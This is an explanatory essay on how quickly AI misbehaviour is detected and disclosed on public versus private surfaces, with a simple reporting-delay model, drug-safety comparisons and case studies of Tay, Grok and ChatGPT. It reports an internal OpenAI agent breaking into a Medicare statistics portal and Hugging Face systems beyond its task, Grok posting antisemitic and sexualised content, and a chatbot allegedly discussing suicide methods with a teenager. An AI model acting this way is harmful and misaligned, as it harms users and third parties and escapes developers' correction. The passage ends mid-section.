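# How quickly AI misbehaviour comes to light in public posts and in private conversations

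## Public and private surfaces, and the stages before a harm is corrected

Chatbots and other AI systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend, such as insulting people, inventing facts, encouraging a user's delusion or breaking into a computer. Before a developer can correct such misbehaviour, somebody has to notice it, recognise it as a fault and tell someone who can change the system. That can take hours or many months, depending partly on whether the misbehaviour happens in public or in a conversation that only one person sees.

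Two cases from 2025 illustrate the range. In July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social platform X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler after a faulty update. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11 after months of private conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Those conversations became public when his parents sued on August 26, 137 days after his death. The date of the lawsuit comes from Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's side. OpenAI denies the allegations and blames the boy's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

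These intervals measure different things. The 16 hours run from a faulty update to a shutdown, and the 137 days run from a death to when it was publicized. Neither is the time the developer took to find out. Comparing such cases fairly requires a few definitions.

### Who can see the output

An *interaction surface* is the place where people encounter an AI system's output, such as a social feed, a private chat or a company's internal software. A surface is *public* if people other than the user can see the output without anyone passing it on, and *private* if only the user and, under some conditions, the developer can see it. Many products are less open than a feed anyone can see but more open than a chat only one person reads.

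| Surface | Who can see the output at once | How it reaches anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account on X | Anyone who comes across the post | No further step |
| Group chat that includes a bot | Every member of the group | A member repeats it or takes a screenshot |
| Chat with a share link | The user; the developer under some conditions | The user creates the link and sends or posts it |
| One-to-one chat | The user; the developer under some conditions | The user tells someone, or somebody else finds the chat history |
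| A company's internal agent | Whoever at the company watches it run or reads its logs, possibly nobody at the time | Its actions leave traces elsewhere, or the company reports them |
| Model on the user's own computer | The user | The user passes it on |

A group chat meets the definition of a public surface, but its audience may be five friends with the same blind spots. A chat that can be shared by link stays private until the user decides to share it, and then it can spread as widely as any public post. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as editing files or sending messages. An internal agent may work for hours with no one reading its output, even when its actions affect a stranger's server.

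One model can produce output on several surfaces at once, so the surface is a property of each output rather than of the model. When X froze Grok's account, users could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI traced the fault to code that governed how Grok read posts on X, so the private chats may well have been free of it. If the fault had been in the model itself, the freeze would have stopped the public replies but not the private ones.

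### From onset to fix

The path from a fault to its correction has seven stages:

1. **Onset.** The condition that produces the misbehaviour takes effect, for instance when an update goes live.
2. **First harmful output.** The system actually does the harmful thing to somebody.
3. **First recognition.** A person sees the output, or its effects, and understands that something is wrong.
4. **The developer learns.** Word reaches someone at the company who can act on it.
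5. **The developer confirms.** Staff establish that the report is true and look for the cause.
6. **The public learns.**
7. **Fix.** The developer stops the behaviour, and with luck removes its cause.

*Detection delay* is the time from the first instance of a misbehaviour until someone able to correct it learns of it, usually from stage two to stage four. *Disclosure delay* is the time from that first instance until the public learns of it, at stage six.

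On a public surface the two delays can nearly coincide. xAI dated its faulty update to about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 and said its staff observed the bad replies the next morning. The detection delay was therefore at most thirteen hours, and anyone reading X could see the posts as they appeared. xAI took longer to explain the failure, publishing its explanation late on Friday, three days after the shutdown.

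The clearest timeline for an agent working out of sight comes from an intrusion into an Australian government website in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that staff had set to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing past agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email in a daily sweep the following afternoon and began to validate it on September 14. The public learned of the breach later that month, when Prime Minister Anthony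 Albanese announced it in New York.

The detection delay depends on whose correction is being considered. OpenAI, which could restrain its agent, knew of the incident within 54 days. Services Australia, which could close the hole in its portal, found out after 84 days, roughly a month of which passed after OpenAI already had the incident on file. The disclosure delay was longer, at a little over three months, and investigators were still examining whether the agent had written files to an internal server when Albanese spoke.

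Some of the gap between detection and disclosure may be deliberate. OpenAI published a framework for reporting model misalignment on September 16, with six reports and apparently no mention of the Australian case. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that the framework puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense, since publicising an open vulnerability invites others to use it, but that does less to explain a month's wait before telling the portal's owner.

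The stages can also happen out of order. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, announced on July 16, 2026 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that the breach and an incident it was investigating internally were the same event. Hugging Face had therefore contained the attack, and the public had known of it for four days, before the company that could correct the model understood what had happened.

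The same case shows that fixing a problem adds a further delay to those two. OpenAI (2026) confirmed its models' role on July 21, and in an update five weeks later it was still describing the steps it was taking on security and model alignment. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do quickly in the meantime: block particular users, cap how much a model can produce in an hour, filter its output or remove a feature, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model altogether. Any of these can stop or limit the behaviour while engineers still do not know its cause.

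Two of the listed stages are hard to date. One is the moment the developer learns of the behaviour. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages in the Raine conversations as self-harm content. If an automatic flag counted as knowledge, the detection delay in that case would be close to zero. But under the definition, the delay ends only when someone able to correct the behaviour learns of it, so a flag that no person reads does not end it.

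The length of the disclosure delay also depends on when the harm began. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with the couple's son by January 2025. Counting from then instead of from his death would lengthen the delay from four and a half months to at least nearly seven. The family could reconstruct this because the chat history survived, but often nobody can establish when a harm began. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures of companies that file with the US securities regulator. For 865 of the incidents, about 45 per cent, the researchers had no start date and had to use the date listed in a database. They also found that the companies providing or deploying the systems had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves.

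A database's date is a poor substitute for the date a harm was detected. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. Car crashes happen in public, and someone at the company presumably knows the same day. Most of the delay therefore probably reflects slow press coverage and record-keeping rather than slow detection. A few very late articles can also raise the mean considerably.

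### Why the delay matters

Delay matters for AI safety because correcting a deployed model prevents only future harms. Suppose a fault causes *r* harmful exchanges a day and is fixed *D* days after the first one. About *r* × *D* harmful exchanges will have happened by then, and no change to the model undoes them. Developers rely on correcting models after release because testing beforehand cannot find everything. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some risks appear only when a model meets other systems or unforeseen misuse, and that some bad outcomes take time to develop. If a model invents a refund policy, the company can compensate the customers it misled. If a user dies, a quick fix cannot reverse the death, but it may still protect the next user. If a single failure were big enough, the first instance could cause nearly all the harm, and even instant detection would come too late to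 help much. Correction also requires that someone still has access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because the restrictions they propose are largely unenforceable once anyone can run a copy.

### What differs besides the surface

Publicity may not explain the whole difference between Grok's 16 hours and Raine's 137 days, because the cases also differ in almost every other way. Grok's replies were blatant and came in a burst, while the Raines' lawyers describe a slow change over months in which a homework helper became a confidant. A cleaner comparison would look at the same behaviour on different surfaces, but real incidents rarely provide one. An analysis should therefore treat other variables separately from the surface.

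How quickly a behaviour comes to light depends partly on its *prevalence*, the share of users, conversations or messages in which it occurs. A fault that occurs in one in ten private chats will probably come to light quickly, because many people will run into it separately. Counting reports does not measure prevalence, however. Abraham and colleagues note that a rising count can mean that the system has become more harmful per use, that more people are using it, or that observers have become more likely to notice and report harm. To separate these explanations, they need a measure of use. For autonomous cars, they have miles driven, from official Californian records. For deepfakes, the best measure they could find was the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to popular deepfake software, with older stars counting for less.

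Misbehaviour also varies in how obvious it is. When Grok called itself "MechaHitler", anyone could see that something was wrong. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot made a less visible mistake when it told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, but the answer looked just like a correct one. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures by how they come to notice. Immediate failures set off an alert within minutes, and delayed ones surface within hours or days. Silent failures emerge only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. The proportion is weak evidence about AI failures in general, because one researcher classified a small sample drawn from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own post-mortems. Her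 examples do show that a failure can go unnoticed even when people see it. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. His own review had caught none of them because they looked like ordinary citations.

Finally, the affected person may not regard the behaviour as harm. Someone whom a chatbot flatters, or confirms in a false belief, may be happy with it and see nothing to report. Arshad describes users who complained in August 2025 that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, lacked the warmth of its predecessor, though OpenAI presented reduced flattery and emotional reliance as one of the improvements. Users disagree on public surfaces too. After xAI repaired Grok, Engadget found users calling for the return of "MechaHitler". This disagreement hardly slowed the correction on X, because many other readers were appalled. A one-to-one chat has no other readers, so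 if the user is content, the developer will have to find the problem without a complaint.

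## How the number of observers sets the detection delay

A user who is upset by a private answer may close the window without reporting it, whereas many more people can see the same fault in a public post, and any of them might report it. The small model below illustrates how much those extra observers matter. It uses round numbers for easy arithmetic and does not describe an actual product.

### A model of the wait for a report

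Suppose a chatbot has N exchanges a day and a share p of them are harmful. The *reporting probability*, q, is the chance that one harmful exchange leads to a report that reaches someone able to act. If the exchanges are independent of one another, Np harmful ones happen each day and reports arrive at an average rate of Npq a day. The mean wait for the k-th report is therefore k/(Npq) days. The report may then sit in a support queue, so the model adds a lag of L days before anyone who can correct the chatbot reads it:

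mean time to detection = k/(Npq) + L

In a private chat, q depends on one person. In public, any reader can report. If v people see an exchange and each reports it with chance r (the letter no longer stands for harmful exchanges per day, which are now Np), then the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − r)^v. So:

q = 1 − (1 − r)^v

If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's exchanges is harmful, a developer who tries 10,000 exchanges before release has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. After release, a million exchanges a day would include about ten harmful ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can give safe answers throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

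If this chatbot posts in public, where 1,000 people see each post and each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a harmful one, the chance that a harmful post is reported (q) is above 99.99 per cent. The first report then comes on average 2.4 hours after the fault goes live. Nearly all of that time is the wait for the first harmful post, because the model includes no delay in readers' reactions. If the chatbot talks to people in private and one harmed user in 500 reports it (q = 0.2 per cent), the first report takes 50 days on average and the tenth takes 500.

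These are averages, and individual waits vary a lot. In the private example, the first report comes within 35 days half the time but takes more than 150 days in one case in twenty. Two identical faults could easily have very different delays, which is another reason not to conclude much from a single pair of cases such as Grok and Raine.

The harm done before detection is again the daily number of harmful exchanges times the delay:

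Np × (k/(Npq) + L) = k/q + NpL

N and p cancel out of the first term. At a reporting probability of 0.2 per cent, the first report comes after 500 harmful exchanges on average. With ten times the traffic, the developer would get that report after five days instead of 50, but 500 harmful exchanges would still have taken place.

The second term does grow with traffic. If the private report waits 90 days to reach someone who can act, another 900 harmful exchanges happen, for a total of 1,400. With ten times the traffic, the total would be 9,500. A popular product gets its reports sooner, but more harmful exchanges happen each day that a report sits unread. In the original example, halving the lag would prevent 450 harmful exchanges, and doubling the reporting probability would prevent 250.

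The table leaves out the lag. Its middle row uses a much smaller public audience, for reasons that follow.

| Surface | q | Mean wait for first report | Mean wait for tenth report | Harmful exchanges by the first report | Harmful exchanges by the tenth report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 1,000 viewers, r = 1% | over 99.99% | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 1 | 10 |
| Public, 44 viewers, r = 1% | 36% | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days | 3 | 28 |
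| Private | 0.2% | 50 days | 500 days | 500 | 5,000 |

A developer can search conversations for the fault instead of waiting for reports, but if only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, it would have to sample a great many to find one.

### How many people see a public post

The assumed thousand viewers is far more than a typical Grok reply on X gets. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 in which X users tagged Grok for a reply. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. The researchers suggest that the person who asked is usually the main reader, which makes many of these public exchanges close to private ones.

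Even 44 viewers make a large difference, however. If each has only a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting, the same as the private user in the example, the first report comes after a little over a day and about 12 harmful exchanges. With 1,000 such viewers, it comes after 2.8 hours. In the model, misbehaviour in public is therefore reported sooner even if strangers are no more likely to report it than the person in the chat.

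Using the average audience instead of the median would be misleading, because attention on X is very uneven. *@GrokSet* (2026), an analysis of conversations between Grok and groups of users, finds that engagement follows a power law, with a few conversations drawing most of the activity. If 99 of every 100 harmful posts have 44 viewers each and the last has about 95,600, the average audience is 1,000. With r at 1 per cent, however, the average reporting probability is only 36 per cent, because most of the viewers are looking at the one post that somebody was certain to report anyway. A fault that occurs across the platform will soon appear in a busy thread, but one confined to obscure threads can go undetected for much longer.

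X's correction system, Community Notes, gives an idea of how a public crowd performs. Users can request a note on a misleading post, and a note appears once contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that only 11.2 per cent of 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about attracted a request for a note. The first request, where there was one, came a median of 7.5 hours after the post, and the first note rated helpful came a median of 21 hours after it. In a separate sample of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, *Fact-check?* (2026) found a displayed note on 3.3 per cent, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first query.

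These shares are not reporting probabilities, because many of the posts had nothing wrong with them and the notes correct users' posts, not Grok's answers. The timings are more useful, and suggest that when a public crowd does react, it takes hours, including several for people to agree after someone has flagged a problem. The model's figure of 2.4 hours leaves out the time readers take to arrive and to agree.

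### How often people report

The 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, which did not involve chatbots, offers a rough check on r. The gunman broadcast it live on Facebook. According to the company's own account, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views and no reports. The first user report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook counted about 4,000 views before it removed the video.

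If 200 separate viewers had each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the video, the chance that none of them would report it was about 13 per cent. The assumed 1 per cent is therefore possible, but a rate much above 1.5 per cent looks unlikely for that audience. Some early viewers may have sympathised with the attacker, so they may be a poor guide to other people. Still, it is hard to believe that readers report a subtly wrong chatbot answer more readily than viewers report a video of mass murder.

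*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied private chats with Cider Chat, an assistant for Google's software developers, following 372 users over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation. Users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6 per cent. These clicks included praise, so the share of turns that drew a complaint was lower. Harmed users may have a stronger reason to click than developers with a mediocre code suggestion, but a click is only useful if someone looks at it. A private reporting probability of 0.2 per cent is thus a plausible guess, though this evidence cannot rule out a figure ten times higher or lower.

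The model also assumes that people who are harmed would want to report it, but some like the exchange. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, meaning roughly that the exchange could weaken the user's own grip on their beliefs, values or actions, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The data include only people who chose to rate a conversation, so the finding may not hold for everyone else. Still, a developer who relied on ratings could mistake some harmful conversations for unusually good ones, and the paper warns that training an AI model on such feedback could reward the behaviour.

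If only one harmed user in ten recognises the harm, q in the private example falls from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent. The first report then takes 500 days and comes after 5,000 harmful exchanges. If no user recognises the harm, no report ever comes. Extra readers help much less than the formula predicts if they miss the same harms as the user, because the formula treats each reader's chance of reporting as independent. If half of all harmful posts look fine to every reader, q cannot rise above 50 per cent however large the audience.

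### What drug safety shows about under-reporting

Medical researchers have measured reporting for much longer. Doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected side effects to regulators on their own initiative, and researchers can compare these reports with the cases they find through systematic searches. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94 per cent of the reactions had never reached the reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

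In the model, the median corresponds to a reporting probability (q) of 6 per cent, or one report for about every 17 reactions. This probability is 30 times the one assumed for private chats. With the same q, the private example would produce its first report in under two days and its tenth in about 17 days.

The evidence is mixed on whether serious harms are reported more reliably. In Hazell and Shakir's review, some studies of general practice put under-reporting at 95 per cent for all adverse drug reactions and 80 per cent for serious ones, but in several hospital studies the figure for serious reactions was still 95 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. The national programme received reports of 4 per cent of the 674 episodes over six years. The same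 paper cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6 per cent of its severe skin reactions, so local practice matters a great deal.

Public attention also seems to affect reporting. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) compared reports to the main American system with rates from active monitoring. The system captured 76 per cent of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, and 13 per cent after influenza vaccine. Public concern about the pandemic vaccine probably explains part of the difference, but it didn't guarantee good reporting. The system captured an estimated 15 to 55 per cent of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after the same vaccine. A Spanish study, *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, found that 27.5 per cent of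 cases after Covid vaccination had reached the regional reporting centre. It suggests that doctors reported more readily for the vaccines that had already caused public alarm.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why professionals who know about a reaction fail to report it. Ignorance, such as not knowing how to report or believing that only serious reactions count, came up in 86 per cent of the studies. Lethargy, which covers lack of time as well as procrastination, came up in 85 per cent. Other studies described people who feared looking foolish for reporting a suspicion, or who thought a single case could add nothing. The reviewers found little change since their earlier review in 2009. Training increases reporting, but the effect wears off.

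These reasons probably apply to chatbots too. Users may not know where to report, may be unsure whether the chatbot was at fault, or may assume that one complaint will change nothing. But the percentages do not carry over, because most of the drug studies concern professionals with some responsibility for noticing side effects. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many drug-safety warnings begin with a clinician deciding that an event is worth reporting, whereas a person alone with a chatbot usually has no such intermediary. Reporting a chat can be much easier than filling in a medical form, though, so q could be higher for blatant faults than it is for drugs.

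A chatbot developer can count its chatbot's exchanges, so it knows N, although it does not know p or q. This puts it in a better position than a drug regulator. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, notes that analysts of spontaneous reports generally do not know how many patients took the medicine.

### When one report prompts others

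The formula for the k-th report treats reports as independent, but in practice they come in clusters. The 69,157 posts in the Community Notes comparison attracted 70,815 requests for notes, about one per post. However, 89 per cent of the posts received no requests, and the rest averaged nine each. If requests had fallen on posts at random, only about 36 per cent would have received none. Some posts were more visible or more misleading, and some requests may have prompted others.

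Turning reports into a rate is risky when many reports can come from one event. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* shows that dividing reports by exposures gives a lower limit on a drug's risk, provided that each harmful event produces no more than one report on average. Private chats normally meet that condition, though the limit can be far below the true risk. In the private example, ten reports in 500 days would give a limit of one harmful exchange in 50 million, when the true figure is one in 100,000. The condition can fail for public posts, because one notorious post may bring hundreds of reports.

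News coverage can have the same effect on harms that happen out of sight. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020), the national centre received an average of six reports a month before any media coverage, about 25 a month during newspaper coverage and 79 a month during television coverage. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24.

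The researchers attribute the increase largely to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect come to feel it or blame the medicine for symptoms they would have had anyway. Coverage may also have encouraged patients with long-standing complaints to finally report them. Counts of reports cannot separate these explanations, and both may be partly right. Similarly, a story about a chatbot may lead some users to recognise what happened to them and others to blame the chatbot for something it did not cause.

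Publicity can nevertheless greatly shorten the detection delay. Suppose the first private report in the example becomes a news story and raises q from 0.2 to 6 per cent. The next nine reports then take 15 days instead of 450, so the tenth arrives on day 65, after 650 harmful exchanges instead of 5,000. Most of the delay and harm now occurs before the first report.

### From single reports to a pattern

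A developer may need ten reports instead of one because a single report is often wrong or impossible to interpret. The review of GLP-1 drugs describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. Investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug judged that the treatment had caused five deaths, but three of those patients had been taking a placebo. A developer faces similar uncertainty when a user who was already ill comes to harm after long conversations with a chatbot.

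Unfounded complaints also take up analysts' time. If the chatbot in the private example receives 20 of them a day, the first genuine report arrives among about 1,000 unfounded ones. Analysts can improve their chances by looking at the content of reports as well as their number. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes a screening method at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which studies an international database of suspected side effects. The method gives priority both to drugs with unusually many reports of a reaction and to series of reports with enough detail to assess. A good enough set of reports can reduce the k an analyst needs.

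Even a large number of complaints may not reveal a pattern if the people receiving them do not know that the product has changed. Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine that Israelis had used for decades, changed formulation in February 2011. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* recounts that health professionals soon began hearing of hormonal problems but did not connect them with the medicine, because they did not know about the change. They had no duty to report suspected reactions to the health ministry, so it learned of only some cases. An investigation later found that similar changes had led to hundreds of reports in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007, and that the company responsible for the drug had not properly passed this information to the ministry. In the same way, if a developer updates a model without telling users, each may notice something odd in a private conversation but have no reason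 to suspect a change that affects everyone.

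## Chatbots that post in public: Tay and Grok

When a chatbot answers people in public, users can compare its answers, and journalists and regulators can read the same posts. In the model above, someone is almost certain to report a widely read post. Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok are two tests of this. People noticed the misbehaviour quickly every time, but the companies did not always correct it quickly.

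### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company's research arm and Bing search unit ran the bot as an experiment (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and used other people's replies to refine its own (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2017, *TayTweets with Trolls*), so anyone could change how it talked by talking to it.

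Some users worked together to bait Tay with racist and sexist remarks, and it was soon posting slurs and praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016), though most accounts say about 16. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised that Friday. He blamed a coordinated attack by some users and said Microsoft would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent.

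Tay's offensive replies were easy to detect because other users could read every one. But this visibility also helped cause the failure, since more people could join in once they saw that baiting Tay worked. The model in the previous section omits this effect because it includes readers only as people who might report a fault.

### Grok on South Africa, May 2025

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, 2025, somebody changed the *system prompt* behind Grok's replies on X. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours when people asked about other things. One such question came from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Another, about a pitcher's salary,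 got an answer about murdered farmers and an anti-apartheid song.

That second example comes from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users noticed first, and even without knowing anything about South Africa they could see that the answers did not fit the questions. Within a few hours the replies stopped and someone deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carried the company's explanation at 9:50 PM Pacific on Thursday, less than 43 hours after the change.

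xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got round the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI had offered a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said then that an employee had pushed through an unapproved change, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls.

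Readers of X could see what Grok was posting and roughly for how long. Only xAI could see who had edited the prompt, so everyone else had to rely on its account. The company restored the earlier prompt and promised stricter reviews. According to The Decoder, it also said it would publish its system prompts on GitHub and set up a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that automated systems had missed.

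### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

The next failure came less than eight weeks later. On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend the company added instructions to the system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In them, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

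Users were soon discussing the instructions themselves, probably helped by xAI's promise to publish its prompts. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), a Fortune story about complaints over the change, appeared at 7:53 AM Pacific on Tuesday, July 8. By then the update that xAI later blamed had been live for almost nine hours, since about 11 PM on Monday.

One exchange went viral on Tuesday. Grok tagged an X account as belonging to a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas, and made an insinuation about her surname, Steinberg. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied with a string of antisemitic stereotypes. CBS News reported that several users pointed out that Grok had the wrong person and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok acknowledged the mistake several times but kept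 repeating it, sometimes in the same conversation. NPR found what appeared to be the video in the screenshot on TikTok from as early as 2021, four years before the floods.

Other people who noticed did not want the fault corrected. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, wrote that "incredible things are happening". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Israel National News counted at least 100 posts in one hour that contained the same antisemitic catchphrase. As with Tay, the attention that made detection certain also led to more harmful posts for as long as the bot stayed on.

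xAI says the update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 PM Pacific. That fits NPR's observation that Grok stopped giving text replies on Tuesday afternoon, though it still answered with images for a while. xAI's staff first saw the bad replies in the morning, so at least three hours passed before the shutdown. *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) shows that the company had commented publicly by 6:08 PM. In that statement, xAI said it could find and fix such problems quickly "thanks to the millions of users on X".

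The claim is partly right. Users did find the problem, and the statement refers to xAI "being made aware" of the posts, which suggests that people outside the company reported them. In its later account, the company said its own staff had observed the replies, and both may be true. But many of the same users were provoking the posts, so the large audience contributed to the problem as well as exposing it.

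The crowd may also have found the fault more slowly than the 16 hours suggest. After the Steinberg exchange drew attention, people began to post other strange Grok replies, some dating back to July 5, according to The Daily Dot. If the older replies had the same cause, the fault was about three days old when xAI disabled the bot. NPR's reporting points to the weekend's prompt change, which xAI removed on Tuesday, while xAI's final explanation points only to Monday night's update. The older replies may also have been ordinary lapses that nobody would otherwise have remembered.

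In that final explanation, xAI said the update had brought back a set of obsolete instructions. Its engineers looked for the harmful ones by *ablation*, removing parts of a system in turn to see what changes. Engadget lists the three passages they identified. The first described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these passages made Grok match whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. The company removed the code, restructured the system around it and published the new prompt.

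CNN supports Storyboard18's report that users could still talk to Grok privately during the freeze. In *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, Gold writes that xAI froze Grok's X account on Tuesday evening, left the private tab open and switched the account back on when it published its explanation at the end of the week. xAI's response was therefore limited to the public account, where the scandal was happening. That need not mean xAI neglected its private users, since the faulty code may have affected only the public replies. Outsiders could test the private version themselves but could not see what it had told anyone else.

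Governments also reacted within days. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. These responses did little for the people Grok had written about. Morrow and Eadicicco report in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that the bot had also posted graphic descriptions of itself raping a civil rights activist. X eventually deleted many of the posts, but other users had already read and copied them.

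### Sexualised images of real people, 2025–26

Grok's account on X could also edit photographs. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter pictures of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

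The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, separately estimated how many of these images were sexualised. The Times took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It then ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to pick out images containing women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that at least 41 per cent of the total, or 1.8 million images, were probably sexualised images of women.

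The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days starting on December 29. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images to estimate that just over three million were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts and notes that AI assisted with the analysis. The CCDH's figure is higher than the Times's largely because it covers two more days and includes men and children as well as women. The CCDH also counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, while the Times describes its own estimate as conservative.

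The figure for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could add to the error. In both studies, the images did not show whether the person pictured had agreed to the edit, so the totals include an unknown number of edits that people made to pictures of themselves.

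An earlier analysis by the research group AI Forensics, covering 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1, also found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Google's Gemini model classified 2 per cent of the images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Three groups outside the company could produce such figures within weeks because Grok had posted the images where anyone could collect them and Tweet Binder supplied a *denominator*, the total with which to compare a count of harms.

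### Two weeks in plain view

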